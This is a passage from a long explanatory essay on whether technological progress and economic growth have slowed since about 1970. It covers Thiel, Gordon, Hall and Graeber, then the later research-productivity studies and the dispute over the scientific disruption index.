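In 2011 Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, published its complaint, *What happened to the future?*, with the motto "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." (Twitter posts were then limited to 140 characters.) In *The End of the Future*, an essay published that October in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Thiel argued that progress had fallen far short of the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s. He wrote that travel had become slower, that oil cost more in real terms than in the crisis of 1979, and that opposition to nuclear power had defeated the industry long before the accident at Fukushima.

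In a 2015 conversation with Cowen, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, Thiel said that innovation had continued in "bits" (computing) but not in "atoms" (transport, energy, medicine and other physical technology). He attributed this mainly to governments regulating atoms and leaving bits alone. Starting a software company might cost $100,000, while getting a new drug past the American regulator cost about a billion dollars. He also described a feedback loop opposite to Kurzweil's, in which years of failure in a field discourage talented people from entering it, which leads to more failure. As an example, he said that no sensible parent would now encourage a child to study nuclear engineering.

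The timing fits this explanation, because the United States greatly expanded environmental and safety regulation around 1970. But Cowen noted that income growth had slowed at about the same time in most rich countries, including countries with different rules. France, for example, kept building nuclear plants after American utilities had mostly stopped ordering them, and by 1990 nuclear power supplied about three quarters of its electricity. French productivity growth still slowed sharply. American rules may explain why the United States has so few new reactors, but they cannot explain most of an international slowdown.

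Founders Fund's complaints were specific enough to check at the end of the decade.

| Complaint in 2011 | Situation by 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Putting a kilogram into orbit costs about $19,000, hardly less than in the 1960s | About $2,700 at the list price of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket |
| Reading a genome is extremely slow and expensive | About $1,000 per human genome, against roughly $10,000 in 2011 |
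| Regulators approve few new drugs | A record 59 in the United States in 2018, against 21 in 2010 |
| Physical limits prevent solar and wind power from competing with conventional energy | The cost of electricity from new solar plants had fallen by about 80 percent since 2010 |
| Crossing the Atlantic takes longer than it used to | No improvement |

Four of the five had improved a great deal. Founders Fund was plainly wrong about solar power, which became cheap through gradual improvement of an old technology, the approach the firm had dismissed. The rocket supports Thiel's belief that a determined company could restart progress in a neglected field, and his firm had invested in SpaceX. That investment is also a reason for caution about the manifesto, whose authors earned their living by persuading people that other investors had overlooked good opportunities.

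Thiel rejected both Kurzweil's view of the future and the usual optimism about the present. He disliked the idea that people could sit back and watch progress arrive like a film, and for the same reason he refused to predict when the stagnation would end. He told Cowen that AI felt "slightly overhyped", and he thought self-driving cars were a more natural candidate for the next important change.

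### Gordon's one-time inventions

Gordon made the most detailed case for a slowdown. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) divided the past 250 years into three industrial revolutions. The first, between 1750 and 1830, produced steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, between 1870 and 1900, produced electric light, the internal combustion engine, running water in cities, the telephone, the phonograph and motion pictures. The third began with commercial computers in about 1960 and led to the internet.

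Gordon thought the second industrial revolution mattered most because it ended so much hardship. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. City streets were full of horses, each dropping 20 to 50 pounds of manure a day. Engineers then spent decades extending the original inventions with highways, air conditioning and household appliances, and had largely finished by about 1970. Gordon argued that nobody could repeat the biggest changes, and that better plumbing adds little once people have plumbing. Indoor temperatures had already gone from freezing in winter and stifling in summer to 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year, and the country had gone from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban.

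His productivity figures fit this account. They cover output per hour in the whole American economy, and the last column gives how long output per hour would take to double at each rate.

| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1891–1972 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3% | 53 years |

The revival of 1996 to 2004, when firms invested heavily in computers and the internet, took growth above its old rate and persuaded many people, including Kling, that acceleration had begun. Gordon thought the revival ended because companies had finished the conversions that computers made possible, such as replacing library card catalogues and paper parts lists with screens. The slowdown continued beyond the period his figures cover. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by about 1.5 percent a year from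 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) splits the long early period in two. Output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.8 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014. On these figures, progress accelerated in the first half of the twentieth century, so the people who saw a rising rate then were right. Gordon attributed the delay before this acceleration to the time electricity and engines took to spread. Growth after 1970 was slow compared with the previous half-century, but about as fast as it had been from 1890 to 1920.

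To show how little the newest inventions mattered, Gordon asked audiences whether they would rather keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, or have everything invented since 2002 but give up the water and the toilets. Almost everyone chose the plumbing. The comparison is unfair because it sets ten years of inventions against one of the most valuable inventions of the previous century. It also measures how much people need a technology, which is a poor guide to how fast technology is advancing. Most people would give up electricity before they gave up farming, but that does not mean progress was fastest ten thousand years ago, when farming began.

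#### Six headwinds

Gordon then argued that growth would be slow even if innovation did not weaken. He started from the 1987 to 2007 growth rate of GDP per person, 1.8 percent a year, and subtracted the effects of six "headwinds". The retirement of the baby boomers lowers the rate to 1.6 percent, and the end of the long rise in schooling lowers it to 1.4. Rising inequality then lowers it to 0.9 percent for everyone outside the richest 1 percent, competition from cheaper foreign labour to 0.7, energy taxes to 0.5, and the repayment of household and government debt to 0.2.

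Gordon admitted that he had chosen the final figure for its shock value, since it equals Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700. Ordinary households soon did better, with the median American household's income rising by well over 10 percent after inflation between 2012 and 2019, though part of that was recovery from the recession. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) found that slower productivity growth explained only half of the fall in American GDP growth after 2006. His forecast of headwinds from ageing, schooling and debt could prove right even if technology has not slowed, so only his claim about one-time inventions contradicts the belief in accelerating change.

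### What forty years of slower growth cost

In 2012 an hour of work in the United States produced $53.90 of output at 2005 prices. Working backwards through Gordon's growth rates gives about $28.40 for 1972. His chart implies that output per hour had been growing by about 2.7 percent a year since 1948, and if it had continued at that rate it would have reached

28.40 · e^(0.0269 × 40) ≈ 83 dollars

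Gordon's exact figure is $83.20. But the choice of earlier period makes a large difference because the postwar decades were exceptionally good, and the longer period from 1891 gives a lower trend.

| Growth after 1972 | Output per hour in 2012 | Actual output compared with this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7% a year, as in 1948–1972 | $83.20 | 35% lower |
| 2.3% a year, as in 1891–1972 | $71 | 24% lower |
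| Actual | $53.90 | |
| 1.4% a year, as in 1972–1996 | $49.60 | 9% higher |

After forty years of slower growth, Americans were producing between a quarter and a third less than they otherwise would have. For someone who works 1,800 hours a year, the loss comes to between $31,000 and $53,000 of output annually, although not all of it would have gone into wages. The internet revival added $4.30 an hour, which made up only about 13 percent of the gap between the slow trend and the fast one.

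This calculation assumes that the old rate could have continued. Gordon argues that it could not, because inventors had used up the opportunities that had made it possible. Thiel blames bad policy for the lost output, whereas Gordon's argument implies that the gap mostly reflects the good luck of earlier generations.

### Travel speed, energy use and life expectancy

Productivity figures are abstract, so the stagnationists also used physical measures, especially travel speed. In Gordon's account, city transport went from 3 miles an hour in a horse-drawn omnibus in 1860 to 40 on the New York subway in 1904. The first American commercial flight, in 1926, carried mail at 90 miles an hour, and by 1958 passengers were crossing the country at 550 in a Boeing 707. Airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel, and the supersonic Concorde stopped flying in 2003.

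All this is correct, but transport can improve in ways other than top speed. The world's airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, at lower real fares and with far fewer deaths per journey. Engineers had stopped making aircraft faster and were making flying cheaper and safer. This progress mostly benefited the billions of people who could not afford to fly in 1970, and did little for those who already could.

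J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who had spent much of his career on nanotechnology, made the fullest argument from energy use in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (Hall 2018). He took Henry Adams's figure of about 7 percent a year for the growth of useful power, traced that growth back to the first steam engines, and called it the Henry Adams curve. He divided the 7 percent into roughly 3 points of population growth, 2 points of better efficiency and 2 points of extra energy per person. Energy use per person stopped growing in the United States in the late 1970s, at about 10 kilowatts.

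Accounts of the loss differ widely. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in the Overcoming Bias post *Elois Ate Your Flying Car* that on the old trend Americans would now use about 30 times as much energy per person. Growth of 7 percent a year over fifty years gives that figure, but the 7 percent includes growth in population and efficiency. At 2 percent a year, energy use per person would have risen by a factor of about 2.7.

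In Next Big Idea Club's *Where Is My Flying Car?*, Hall said that the failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s followed a "remarkable, stark pattern". Forecasts that needed plentiful energy, such as space travel and flying cars, mostly failed, while those in computing did well. This agrees with Albright's finding about Kahn and Wiener's list. The pattern doesn't show that a lack of energy caused the failures, because lower demand for powerful machines would also flatten energy use. Real GDP per person roughly doubled after 1975 while energy use per person stayed level, so an economy can grow considerably without using more energy per person.

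Gordon wrote that life expectancy improved three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second. In official figures, a newborn American could expect to live about 47 years in 1900, 68 in 1950 and 77 in 2000, a gain of 21 years followed by 9. But most of the early gain came from saving infants and children, and it could not be repeated once most of them survived. Americans who had reached 65 gained only about 2 more years of life between 1900 and 1950, and nearly 4 between 1950 and 2000. For older people, then, medical progress sped up during the period when Gordon thought it slowed. American life expectancy later stopped rising, and was 78.8 years in both 2012 and 2019. Drug overdoses were a major reason, and life expectancy continued to rise in most other rich countries.

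### Did the statistics miss the gains?

Many who believed progress was still fast replied that GDP leaves out most of the benefit of the internet. When a free online encyclopedia replaces printed ones, publishers lose sales and GDP may fall, even though readers have more information. Henderson made this point in his review of Cowen's book for the Cato Institute, where he also disputed the subtitle's claim that America "Got Sick." Kevin Carson, in FEE's *The Great Stagnation* (2012), went further and argued that measured growth had slowed because technology was advancing faster.

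The economist Chad Syverson tested this reply in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). He calculated that if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004, American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher. He also collected other economists' estimates of how much consumers gain from internet services beyond what they pay. The largest by far was less than a third of the missing output. Finally, he compared dozens of countries and found that productivity had slowed just as much where people used little digital technology as where they used a lot. If the statistics were missing growth from free digital goods, the countries that used digital technology most should have shown the largest apparent slowdown.

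Syverson's figures concern the slowdown after 2004. Free digital goods are an even weaker explanation for the earlier slowdown, which began in about 1972, when hardly anyone outside a few laboratories had used a computer network. Statisticians have also always missed some gains. Gordon was puzzled that American growth was slow between 1906 and 1928, just as electricity, cars and plumbing were spreading through the cities, and he suspected the data were wrong. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has worsened, and there is little evidence that it has worsened enough. It probably makes the stagnation look somewhat deeper than it was.

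Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both at MIT, accepted the disappointing figures but thought that the main digital gains were still to come. ITIF's *No More Growth?* (2012) cites Brynjolfsson as an example of those who expected robust productivity growth and Cowen as an example of those who expected stagnation. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Brynjolfsson and McAfee compared the growth of computing to an old story about a man who asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, and so on. After 32 squares he has about four billion grains, roughly the harvest of a large field, and the quantities become absurd only on the second half of the board. Counting from 1958, with a doubling every 18 months, they estimated that computing reached the halfway point in about 2006.

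If computing power translated directly into output, growth should have risen soon after that date. Instead, American TFP grew by only 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, the slowest of the recent periods. Like Kurzweil's charts, the story doesn't show how much each doubling of hardware adds to output. Brynjolfsson also argued that firms need years to reorganise around a new technology, and a decade of slow productivity growth could not refute that.

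DNA sequencing is the best example of a physical technology that improved faster than computers. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $10,000 in 2011, a nearly ten-thousandfold drop, while Moore's law would have given a factor of about 30. This does not fit easily with Thiel's division between bits and atoms, because sequencing machines do chemistry. But cheap sequencing was a research tool, and it led to few new treatments for patients in those years. A stagnationist can accept that some fields advance quickly, because the claim is about the whole economy, where even a large advance has little effect until many people use it.

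### Graeber, Hall and the politics of the slowdown

Most of these writers favoured free markets, but David Graeber, an anarchist anthropologist prominent in the Occupy Wall Street protests, shared their complaint. In *Of Flying Cars and the Declining Rate of Profit* (2012), he asked what had happened to the force fields, Mars colonies and robot servants that children of his generation had expected. He thought that innovation had begun to slow in the 1950s and 1960s and that the space race had hidden this from the public. He mocked Toffler for announcing in 1970 that everything was accelerating, just as the acceleration stopped. The crew of Apollo 10 had travelled at about 25,000 miles an hour in 1969, and no one had gone faster when Graeber wrote.

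Graeber offered two explanations. The first was that governments and companies had moved research money away from technologies that might upset the social order, such as robot factories, and towards those useful for surveillance, work discipline and war. He claimed that about 95 percent of American funding for robotics research came through the Pentagon. Companies also found it cheaper to move factories to low-wage countries than to automate them. He admitted that this could not explain why well-funded fields had also disappointed, which he blamed on management. He argued that scientists spent their time writing proposals for rivals to judge, so they had to promise results they already expected, and original ideas were at a disadvantage.

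Some of his evidence was wrong. He wrote that the growth of scientific papers and patents levelled off around 1970, but American patent grants more than tripled between 1966 and 2012, and the number of papers published worldwide was still rising by about 4 percent a year in the 2010s. He dismissed the sequencing of the human genome as nearly useless. He also complained that no computer could hold an interesting conversation, which was fair in 2012 but stopped being true about ten years later.

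Hall came from the other side of politics but made a similar list of missing technologies. He blamed their absence on government funding, regulation and the counterculture of the 1960s. *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a largely admiring review from The Roots of Progress, describes his main example of the harm done by government funding. In Hall's account, after President Clinton launched a $500 million nanotechnology programme, researchers in neighbouring fields relabelled their own work to qualify for the money. They also attacked the original goal of building things atom by atom, which then lost both funding and respectability. Hall thought the protest movements had turned many talented people against technology, and he called their fear of energy "ergophobia".

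He tended to exaggerate the damage. He cited an estimate that lawsuits cost the United States about 2 percent of GDP, assumed that most of this cost began around 1980, and concluded that the economy would now be twice its actual size without it. As the economics writer Noah Smith pointed out, saving 2 percent of GDP raises its level by 2 percent once. For the economy to be twice as large after 35 years as it would otherwise have been, growth would have to be about 2 percentage points faster every year. Larger effects are possible if the lawyers would otherwise have become inventors, but the estimate doesn't measure them. Seliger (2020), in a review also titled *Where Is My Flying Car?*, gave a plainer reason for the lack of flying cars: flying is difficult, uses a lot of energy and is disastrous when people do it badly.

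Michael Bhaskar wrote in The Spectator in 2021 that belief in a slowdown had spread across the intellectual spectrum, from libertarian entrepreneurs to anarchist academics. Thiel and Graeber shared a stage in New York in 2014 and agreed that the future they had expected had not arrived. Such broad agreement makes it unlikely that the thesis is merely a cover for one political programme, but it is weaker evidence that the thesis is true, because these writers relied on many of the same examples, above all the moon landings and the Concorde. Their explanations also conflict. Hall blamed the state for funding science, and Graeber blamed it for funding the wrong science in a corporate style, so both traced the slowdown to something they already opposed.

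### Why technologists listened

Huebner had reached a similar conclusion in 2005, but almost no one outside futures research paid attention. Cowen's book brought him to technologists' attention, according to Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, who interviewed him in *Patrick Collison has a Few Questions for Tyler* (Conversations with Tyler, 2017). The New Yorker reports that "Where's my flying car?" quickly became a catchphrase in Silicon Valley.

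The argument was taken more seriously than Huebner's partly because of its evidence. Huebner had counted events in a reference book and fitted a curve to them, while Cowen and Gordon used productivity figures that economists already trusted. They also wrote shortly after a financial crisis had made people doubt that growth was automatic. Thiel had made a fortune in software and was a major donor to the Singularity Institute, so technologists could hardly dismiss him as someone who disliked or misunderstood their work.

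The new dissenters also wanted progress to be faster. Huebner's curve implied that people were approaching a limit they could do little about. Thiel and Hall told engineers that their work mattered more than ever and that other people were obstructing it. Even Cowen's milder argument suggested looking for the next set of easy gains. In 2019 Collison and Cowen called in *The Atlantic* for a new field of "progress studies" to examine why some places and periods advance faster than others, and the progress movement formed around that idea. Stripe's publishing house released a new edition of Hall's book in 2021.

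By 2019, part of Silicon Valley and many economists, who could see the slowdown in their own data, had accepted the stagnation thesis. Commentators in general were slower to change their minds. That year ITIF set out to rebut several claims of acceleration, including one from the head of the World Economic Forum and a McKinsey estimate that change was happening ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

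## 2017 to 2025: evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find

Cowen and Gordon had good evidence that growth slowed after 1970, but they explained it mainly with historical examples. A few years later, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, 2017) proposed a mechanism that researchers could measure. The paper argued that progress had continued only because firms and governments kept adding researchers, while each researcher contributed less and less to growth. A draft circulated by the end of 2016, and the final version appeared in 2020.

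### How much research progress takes

The study defines research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured the growth rate of technology by growth in total factor productivity (TFP). They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. By this measure, research effort stays the same if research budgets and salaries both double.

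Most growth models of the time assumed that research productivity was constant. If 100,000 researchers produced growth of 2 percent a year, the same number could do so forever, and 200,000 would produce 4 percent. American data do not fit this assumption. Research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41.

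The table gives the results for particular fields. Ranges come from using two measures of research effort, which for diseases were scientific publications and clinical trials.

| Measure of progress | Period | Change in research productivity a year | Years to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 |
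| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 9 to 16 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21 at the faster decline |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% | 12 to 116 |
| Heart disease survival | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | 10 to 19 |

Chips are the best-known case. By 2014 the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going. The figure depends on which research counts. The narrowest industry-wide measure gives a factor of 8, and a draft discussed in Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016) gave 25. Research effort at Intel alone rose 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

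Research productivity has followed a less regular path in medicine. In cancer research, it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so progress in a young field can get easier before it gets harder.

Research productivity fell across the whole economy as well as in the case studies. The case studies alone could mislead if research productivity falls within each technology while inventors keep creating new ones, as when electricity followed steam. The economy-wide figures include those new technologies.

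Those figures are also the roughest. Their measure of research spending includes the cost of making software, books, music and films, and TFP reflects much besides invention. Because researchers may also duplicate one another's work, the authors repeated the calculation assuming that useful research rises only as effort to the power of 3/4. A 23-fold increase in effort then counts as about a tenfold one, and research productivity falls by a factor of about 19, which is less than half the original estimate but still a very large decline.

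A more basic objection is to measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a post from a Washington think tank, pointed out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and argued that it was odd to be surprised that the next doubling took more people than the first. Measured in transistors rather than percentage growth, a researcher's yearly contribution to chip density was roughly 160,000 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", but percentage growth is the relevant measure for claims of accelerating change.

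### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

Charles Jones, one of the four economists, had proposed an equation for this pattern in 1995. Economists call it an idea production function, because it relates new ideas to the people looking for them:

growth rate of A = α · S · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If β is 0, research productivity is constant, as in the older models. With a fixed number of researchers, the equation becomes Sandberg's with φ = 1 − β, so any positive β means φ is below 1.

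Suppose technology grows at a steady rate g. The right-hand side must then stay constant. But A rises by g a year, so A^(−β) falls by β · g a year, and S has to rise by the same percentage to make up for it:

growth rate of S = β · g, and therefore g = (growth rate of S) / β

The 2017 version of the study put β at 3.4 for the American economy, because research productivity fell by about 5.1 percent a year while TFP rose by 1.5 percent. To keep TFP growing at 1.5 percent, research effort must grow by 5.1 percent a year, doubling every 13 or 14 years. For chips β is only 0.2, so each percent of progress made the next only slightly harder. Research productivity still fell quickly because the technology was advancing by 35 percent a year.

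Now suppose that the number of researchers stops growing. With S fixed, A^β rises by the same amount every year, which gives

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β) and growth rate at time t = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

where A₀ and g₀ are the level and growth rate when hiring stops. Using the study's estimates:

| Years after hiring stops | TFP growth | TFP level | TFP level if growth had stayed at 1.5% | Growth in chip density |
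| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5% | 100 | 100 | 35% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 113 | 116 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 123 | 135 | 15% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 145 | 212 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 170 | 448 | 4% |

TFP growth halves within 20 years, and the doubling time for chips lengthens from two years to nearly five. However, technology never stops improving, and the equation sets no upper limit on it. The study therefore supports the weaker dissenting claim, that progress slows, but gives no reason to expect the S-curves of Huebner and Modis.

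In this model, growth accelerates only if the research workforce grows at a rising rate. American research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from the 1930s, much faster than the population, because research took a growing share of the economy. That share cannot rise forever, and if the number of researchers eventually grows by 1 percent a year, then with a β of 3.4, TFP would grow by only about 0.3 percent a year, unless machines can also do research.

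### Two readings of the same result

Both sides of the dispute could use these findings. Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-founded, presented the draft as support for his Great Stagnation thesis. Optimists pointed out that progress had continued for decades despite the growing difficulty. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, a site for the progress movement, accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them, partly by putting more effort into the search. Since growth has accelerated over most of human history, the post concludes that people's ability to find ideas has usually grown faster than the difficulty.

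The history supports the optimists' view, but much of the improvement came from population growth and from more people going into research. Populations in rich countries are no longer growing fast enough to repeat this.

The study's figures imply that research productivity had already fallen about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, when American growth was unusually fast. This is a problem for the stagnationists, because it means that falling research productivity cannot by itself explain why growth slowed after 1970. Bloom and colleagues suggested that slower growth in research effort might have contributed to the slowdown of the fifteen years before they wrote.

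### Is science becoming less productive?

Growth figures measure science only indirectly, so others assessed the discoveries themselves. In *The Atlantic* in 2018, Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen reported a survey in which scientists compared pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. Physicists rated work from the 1910s through the 1930s above most later work, while in chemistry and medicine the later discoveries did slightly better. Collison and Nielsen concluded that the best science was about as good as before, although the world was spending vastly more on research.

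The survey is a poor test of total scientific output, because the Nobel committees award about one prize a year in each field no matter how many good discoveries there are. If scientists now made ten Nobel-quality discoveries a year instead of two, the survey could miss most of the increase. The survey also covered little work done after 1990, since the committees had not yet rewarded much of it.

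In *Is the Rate of Scientific Progress Slowing Down?* (2019), Cowen and Ben Southwood reviewed many measures, including productivity, patents, crop yields, life expectancy and Moore's law, and found wide-ranging evidence of a slowdown. But most of these measure technology or the economy, and several overlap with the evidence of Bloom and colleagues, so they are not all independent evidence of a slowdown.

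Another economist, Benjamin Jones, had offered a plausible cause in 2009. He found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams, and argued that they had more to learn before they could add anything new.

### The disruption index

The most widely reported evidence on science came from *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published in *Nature* in 2023. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that the average work had become much less likely to displace the research it built on.

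They measured this with the CD index (for "consolidation" and "disruption"), which is calculated from the works that appear in the five years after a paper. Let

- F be the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references
- B be the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- R be the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

Then

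CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means later researchers cite the paper but not the earlier work it references, as they might if the paper had made that work obsolete. If six later works cite only the paper, four cite both it and its references, and ten cite only its references, the score is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1.

An important paper can have a low score. Park, Leahey and Funk compared two examples from Nobel-winning research. The 1953 paper by James Watson and Francis Crick on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which gave chemists a practical way to calculate the behaviour of electrons, scores −0.22 because it built on theorems that people continued to cite.

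The average can also fall without any loss of breakthroughs. According to a later statement from INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the study found that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a fast-growing literature. As with Huebner's inventions, the speed of progress depends more on the total than on the average.

#### Papers with no recorded references

A paper with no references has no B or R, so it scores exactly 1 if anyone cites it. If a database lost the reference list of the paper in the example above, the paper's ten citations would give it a score of 10/10 instead of 0.1.

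Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that missing references in the data produced most of the reported decline. Older records were more likely to lack references, and a work with no recorded references scores 1, the maximum. A bug in plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score out of the charts in the *Nature* paper, though they still counted in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed the works that scored 1, the decline nearly disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

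They ran three further checks:

- They looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references. In fact 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them.
- They added a variable to the original statistical model for whether the database listed any references. In a free database of 40 million papers, this raised the share of the variation in scores that the model could explain from 15 to 95 percent.
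- They shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number that each work made and received. The average score fell almost exactly as it had in the real data.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the free database was the problem. A fifth of the critics' sample was material other than research, including obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, none of which would cite earlier research. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database used in the 2023 study. Web of Science had recorded the references of 45 correctly, and the study had excluded the other three.

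This weakens the check on individual papers, but the critics had also found that the decline almost vanished in Web of Science when they removed the papers scoring 1. The researchers' best reply was to run the critics' model on the original data. Predicted scores still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They also argued that shuffling preserves part of the formula, roughly R, which builds a decline into the shuffled data. When they left R out of the index, scores fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data.

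In a sample of 22 million papers, even a trivial decline would be statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more. A fall of 0.082 is only 4 percent of the index's range, from −1 to 1. But most papers score close to zero, and a gain of that size would lift a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. The decline is also nearly as large as the gap between the average paper, at 0.040, and the average Nobel-winning paper, at 0.131. The study presents this comparison as proof that the decline is large, but it could equally mean that the index is not a very good measure of great discoveries.

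*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on 12 August 2026, and neither side conceded. By then the critics had softened their title to say that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. Their senior author, Vincent Ginis, still maintained in a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, but he added that this does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports a remaining dispute over whether the critics properly reconstructed the Web of Science data, which are not public. Missing references probably exaggerated the decline first reported, but a smaller one probably remains in the scores.

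#### Does the index measure innovation?

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) showed in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that scores also fall as the literature grows, a problem that perfect records would not fix. As researchers publish more papers, they cite older work more often, and R rises. If R in the example rose from 10 to 90, the score would drop from 0.1 to 0.02, although nothing had changed in the works that cite the paper. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues point to a study of 114 million papers that allowed for citation inflation and still found a decline, so the result seems to depend on how researchers adjust for it.

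*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, especially in information technology. One reason this differs from findings of a decline is that the patent data start in 1976. A patent from 1980 mostly cites older patents that are missing from the data, which makes it look more disruptive than it was.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index altogether. They were responding to a *Science* paper that used it to argue that researchers become less disruptive with age, and linked this to the absence of mandatory retirement.

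The defenders' broadest evidence is *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies of papers, patents, products, legal cases, music and visual art. Most of the studies found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the inventory. Studies that use versions of the same index can share its faults, so the studies that use no citations are more valuable, but they don't all agree. Kelly and colleagues compared the wording of patents and found a wave of breakthroughs after 1980.

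### Have ideas or growth become harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues compared research spending directly with economic growth, so their figures cannot show whether researchers are producing fewer ideas for the money or the economy is getting less growth from the same number of ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separated these two possibilities by using confidential census records to match patents to American firms from 1977 to 2021.

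They found no general decline in the first step. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier studies had relied on, but rose among all firms. Citations and breakthroughs, the latter measured with the index of Kelly and colleagues, also rose relative to research spending, even among listed companies. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent could expect about 2.6 percent more patents, compared with about 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. Returns still diminished within each firm, but less than before.

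A sample confined to manufacturers would have missed most of the later breakthroughs, because invention had moved to other industries. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, while the share held by firms in information, management and professional services reached 66 percent.

The second step had not weakened either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. The growth that patents did not account for declined, particularly after 2002, so the slowdown seems to have come from something other than firms' own inventions.

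Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Many inventions stay secret, and American firms began patenting far more software during these years. But the link between patents and growth did not loosen, as it should have if firms were simply patenting weaker ideas. A more serious problem is one Fort and colleagues allow for: firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas. The average new idea would then be worth less to the economy, even if the inventing firm profited as much as before. That would be close to what Bloom and colleagues meant by ideas getting harder to find, because they defined an idea by its effect on productivity.

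The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. It is well established that a given rate of growth now takes far more research than it did in the mid-twentieth century. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of Bloom's evidence and related work, describes the same pattern across several fields. The cause is still unsettled. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, suggests that ideas might instead be harder to sell. The cause matters for policy and for forecasts about AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, argues that many more researchers may not restore fast growth if research is not the main constraint.

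Ekerdt and Wu offer a different explanation from Jones's for falling research productivity. In work from 2024, cited by Fort and colleagues, they argue that productivity falls while research draws in more people, because the newcomers are less suited to it than those already there. Bloom and colleagues had tried to allow for this by counting lower-paid researchers as less than one person, but pay may not reflect talent for research very well. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, the decline is temporary and should end once the share of people in research stops rising, whereas in Jones's equation growth begins to fade at that point.

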